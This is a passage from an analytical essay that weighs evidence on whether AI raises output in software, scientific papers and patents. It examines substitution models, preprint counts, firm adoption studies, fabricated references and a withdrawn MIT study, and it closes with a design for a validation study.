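Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's work on it.

Suppose that AI multiplies output at one stage by *G* and that people put the same effort into the next stage as before. In the fitted model, the gain at the next stage is

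G_next = (0.75·G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, and 0.75 is the estimated weight of the earlier stage's output. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula to this figure gives a multiplier of 1.54 for files. Applying it to each result in turn gives 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for repositories and 1.09 for releases, close to the measured effects.

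If AI produced unlimited code at no cost, *G* would be infinite and the first term would vanish. Files would rise by 59%, but releases by only about 9.5%. The measured 20% rise in releases for supervised agents is above that limit, which suggests that agents also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues conclude the same from the files, commits and pull requests.

The 0.25 is a rough figure, because Demirer and colleagues fitted it to autocomplete alone and assumed every stage works the same way. They also held human effort fixed, although developers who save time on coding can spend it on review. They call the result suggestive and warn that it may not apply outside software. A laboratory might have a tighter bottleneck because its bench work takes so long, or a looser one if analysis was holding up its papers.

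Releasing more software does not necessarily lead to more use of it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps did little for consumers, though they accept that good new apps could be hard to find among so many. Their conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the number of apps that found a modest audience may have grown even as the share fell. At those shares, 50,000 apps would include 10,500 with at least ten ratings, and 100,000 would include 14,000.

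Estimates of the gain in coding itself vary widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits by 170,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly output by only 3.6%. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much it raises output. Part of the gap between this estimate and that of Demirer and colleagues must come from timing, because the 2025 study predates most use of coding agents.

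Longer working hours may also account for part of a rise in output. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports studies in which developers using AI released more software but also worked longer hours. If releases rose by 20% and hours by 10%, for example, releases per hour would rise by only about 9%.

### More manuscripts, and a weaker signal of quality

For papers, the closest equivalent is Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 from arXiv (strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). To find AI-assisted papers, they scored each abstract with a version of Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method, using text from GPT-3.5 as the AI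 comparison. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that passed a threshold. They excluded core AI research so that the boom in that field would not look like an effect of using AI.

After adopting AI, researchers posted 36% more manuscripts on arXiv than similar non-adopters, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The gains were largest for those who probably find English hardest. They ranged from 43% to 89% for people with Asian names at institutions in Asia, compared with 24% to 46% for people with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This pattern supports the idea that AI made writing easier. If researchers simply tended to adopt AI in productive years, the gains would not obviously be larger for one group.

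But faster writing alone would have to save a lot of time to produce these gains. In the imagined laboratory, writing takes 10 of 100 days, so eliminating it would allow only 11% more papers. A 53% gain requires cutting the time per paper by about 35%, because 1/1.53 is about 0.65. Some of these researchers may spend that share of their time on writing, and AI may have helped with other tasks too. They may also have posted drafts they would once have abandoned, or divided the same research into more papers.

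Selection could account for some of the rest. As in the study by Hao and colleagues, prolific authors have more chances to count as AI users, and a first flagged paper may mark the start of a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity and do not claim a causal effect. Their result is good evidence that detected AI use and higher output go together, but the percentages are uncertain estimates of how much AI added.

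They also used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality, and scored each text's complexity from the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

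Before chatbots, polished technical prose was modest evidence that an author had taken care over the research. AI can now produce such prose for weak research too. Reviewers may also dislike text that sounds like a chatbot, so a low score may partly reflect style. Even so, an analyst can't assume that the extra manuscripts are as good as the earlier ones.

In February 2023 Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Afterward, readers who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often than those who came through Google, and chose papers that were slightly newer and less cited. This result does not depend on detecting AI text, and it is evidence that AI changed how people search the literature, a change in research work that paper counts might not capture.

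### Firms that install AI

Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, made a similar comparison for 2,600 listed US companies and 791,040 patents filed from 2011 to 2021. They used a commercial database of software installations to find the year each company first installed an AI product, such as the machine-learning toolkit TensorFlow. The database draws on interviews with senior IT executives and on sources such as job postings, so the measure still depends partly on what companies report. Of the 2,600 companies, 518 had adopted AI by 2021.

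Three years after adoption, these companies filed about 19% more patents than the comparison group. Patents per inventor and patents per dollar of R&D both rose by 18%. The new patents also received more citations, and the gain extended beyond patents about AI.

To test for reverse causation, Acharya and colleagues compared patenting trends before adoption and found no significant difference. They also looked for a source of AI adoption unrelated to a company's current plans, and used the links it had in 2010 to universities with strong AI research through the scientists and engineers it had hired. Such links should make it easier to find AI staff later. The main results held when they used these links to correct for selection, and when they controlled for links to the ten top-ranked universities.

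However, companies with good access to these universities might have become more inventive even without AI. The links also have only one value per company, so this check compares different companies and lacks the main advantage of following the same company over time.

A bigger limitation is that the installation record doesn't show whether a company used AI for research. A retailer that installs machine learning to forecast sales counts as an adopter, and retail was among the industries with the highest adoption rates. The extra patents could come from a general modernisation that included AI, or from new staff. Acharya and colleagues found that adopters expanded their inventor workforce and R&D spending. Because the patent data end in 2021, the three-year effect can only come from companies that adopted AI by 2018. That estimate reflects machine learning before ChatGPT, so it can't validate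 indicators of chatbot or agent use.

Arenas Díaz, Piva and Vivarelli (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a complement to other innovation activities*, studied research spending rather than results. They used a survey of Spanish manufacturers to test whether firms that had AI in 2018 spent more on R&D in 2022. They argue that if AI makes research more productive, firms should find it worthwhile to do more research.

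In the study's data, 46% of firms that used AI did R&D in 2022, compared with 24% of firms that did not. After adjusting for size, industry, region, graduate staff and a few other characteristics, the gap shrank from 22 percentage points to about 10. Characteristics missing from the main model might explain much of the remaining gap. The most obvious is a firm's earlier R&D. A firm with a large research department in 2017 could easily have installed AI in 2018 and still had the department in 2022.

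This sample hardly allowed a comparison before and after adoption, because only 10 of the 1,015 firms started using AI between the two years. Another 218 used it in both years, 780 in neither, and 7 stopped. The definition of AI also included automatically guided vehicles, which may move goods around a warehouse. The association between AI use and research spending is real, but it is weak evidence that AI led firms to spend more, and it does not show whether they discovered more.

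### When the count rises without more research

All of these comparisons are limited by the quality of the output they count, and some of the papers now counted add little or nothing to knowledge.

For example, anyone with access to a large public health survey can test whether one of its variables is associated with another, and a chatbot can help write the code and the paper. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for unusual growth in papers based on 36 public health datasets. For each dataset, they forecast the number of papers from the trend before 2023. The actual number exceeded the forecast by more than chance would explain for nine of the datasets.

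The nine produced about 11,577 more papers than expected in 2025, roughly half their total that year, according to GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026). The number of papers using CDC WONDER, a US government database, grew 17-fold between 2022 and 2025, while the number mentioning genomics, which Spick and colleagues used for comparison, grew 1.4-fold. The word "trends" appeared in 69% of CDC WONDER paper titles in 2025, up from 20% in 2022.

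Formulaic papers can also produce false positives at a predictable rate. Suppose a survey covers 200 possible causes and 50 health outcomes, which makes 10,000 pairs. If none of the pairs were related, testing them all at the usual 5% threshold would still find about 500 "significant" associations, and each could become a paper unless researchers corrected for the number of tests. An economist who measured research output by counting papers would then include up to about 500 false findings.

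It is harder to say how many of the 11,577 papers exist because of AI. Spick and colleagues attribute the boom only partly to AI, and commercial "paper mills", which sell manuscripts to people who need publications, existed before ChatGPT. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about manuscripts that largely repeat each other in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*. Such papers inflate counts of research output whether or not AI caused them.

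Invented references are more direct evidence of carelessness. In a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported an audit of almost 2.5 million biomedical papers. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* (2026) reproduces much of the letter. The team checked each reference that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one paper, against the record for that number. When the two didn't match, they searched four databases for the title, and if none contained it, they classed the reference as fabricated.

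In 2023 one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 share. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers grew faster, from about 4 to 57.

These counts are probably too low. Reviewers confirmed 91% of a sample of flagged references, but the team did not measure how many fake references it missed. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so the method could catch a fake reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. The audit excluded the 23% of references with no identifier, where fakes may be more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions a much higher estimate from *Nature* that tens of thousands of 2025 publications might contain invalid references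 generated by AI.

The timing of the rise is consistent with chatbots being the cause, since they often invent references, but CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) notes that Topaz's team also considered paper mills and changes in which journals the database covers as explanations. One pair of authors appeared on 11 papers with 15 fabricated references in a single surgical journal. Fake references are also a poor measure of AI use. One in 277 papers (0.36%) contains a fake reference, while marker words suggest that AI helped to write about two-thirds or more of biomedical papers by the end of 2025. The rise is evidence that some authors and reviewers do not check references, and a paper whose authors have not checked them deserves less weight in a count of results.

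### The materials laboratory that economists could not see

The study that seemed to test most directly whether AI leads to more and better research output turned out to be unusable. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described 1,018 scientists in the research laboratory of a large, unnamed US company. The company had supposedly given an AI tool for designing materials to randomly chosen teams at different times.

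The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. It also reported that AI had automated 57% of the work of generating ideas, and that the best scientists gained most because they were better at judging the tool's suggestions. No other study had reported adoption, task share, patents and products from a single randomised experiment.

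The paper became well known before any journal published it. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it, *The Wall Street Journal* and *Nature* reported on it, and other researchers cited it, including Baily and colleagues in early versions of their work on growth. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts with Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv and from consideration at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. MIT did not publish details of the review, citing student privacy.

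Because of the withdrawal, neither these numbers nor any later estimates that depend on them can be used as evidence about whether AI helps materials scientists, no matter how many reports cite the experiment. The withdrawal itself is also not evidence that AI fails to help them.

The usual checks would not have helped much. Economists could examine the statistical method, which was sound on paper, but randomisation protects against selection only if it took place. Because the company was anonymous, outsiders could not look up its patents or ask its scientists whether they had used the tool. The studies above are easier to check. Anyone can download the preprints Kusumegi and colleagues used, and much of the GitHub activity Demirer and colleagues studied is public, although they also used confidential Microsoft records. When a company has good reasons for secrecy, a second team or an auditor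 could still confirm that the laboratory, the tool and the records exist.

### What a sound validation study would look like

No study seems to have followed a broad sample of research projects from the daily work to the final paper or patent. Such a study could test most of the indicators in this field against the same data.

The study should start with a random sample of perhaps 300 projects, drawn from lists of grants and company projects when they begin. Starting from published papers would leave out failed projects, and AI might affect how many fail. Starting from volunteers who like AI would repeat the problem with the surveys. With 300 projects, an estimate that half of all projects use AI would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, if nearly everyone agreed to take part.

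Each team would log its working time by task, with software recording work on screens and people noting their time at the bench. The logs would include time spent using AI and checking its output. Researchers would also interview the team every month or two, because a log can't show whether someone threw away the AI's analysis or would have skipped the task without AI. Two people could then separately estimate AI's task share for each project from the logs and interviews. If they often disagreed, the study would at least show how vague that quantity is.

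Logs alone can't show what would have happened without AI. The organisers could give randomly chosen teams early access to a better model, and give the other teams the same model six months later. This is easier to accept than a ban on AI and would help separate the model's effect from the team's ambition. However, it would measure only the gain from the better model, not the whole gain from AI.

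When the papers and patents appear, a separate group who have not seen the logs would apply the usual indicators by counting marker words, searching the methods sections, reading the declarations and recording any mention of AI in the patents. Suppose the logs show that AI helped with the research in 120 of the 300 projects, and that papers or patents from 12 of those 120 projects, and from 4 of the other 180, report such help. The disclosure rate is then 10%, and the rate of empty mentions is about 2%. Analysts who try to estimate actual use from mentions lack these two rates.

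Even so, with only 12 cases, the true disclosure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. If 5% of all patents mentioned help from AI, the share that actually had it could be anywhere from about 19% to 74%. The study would therefore need a second, cheaper part, in which several thousand authors and inventors each answer a short confidential questionnaire about one particular paper or patent. The 300 logged projects would show how far to trust those answers.

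Specialists would rate each project's findings without knowing how much AI the team had used, and other laboratories would try to repeat a sample of the experiments. The specialists would have to rate unpublished findings too, because counting papers would reward a team for splitting one result into five papers. Citations and products would take several more years to appear.

The organisers should publish their plan before they see any results and deposit the logs with an institution that lets other researchers check them under confidentiality rules. They would also need to recruit new projects every year. Marker words that identified AI text in 2024 had become less reliable by 2026, and a disclosure rate could change as soon as a journal adds a question to its submission form.
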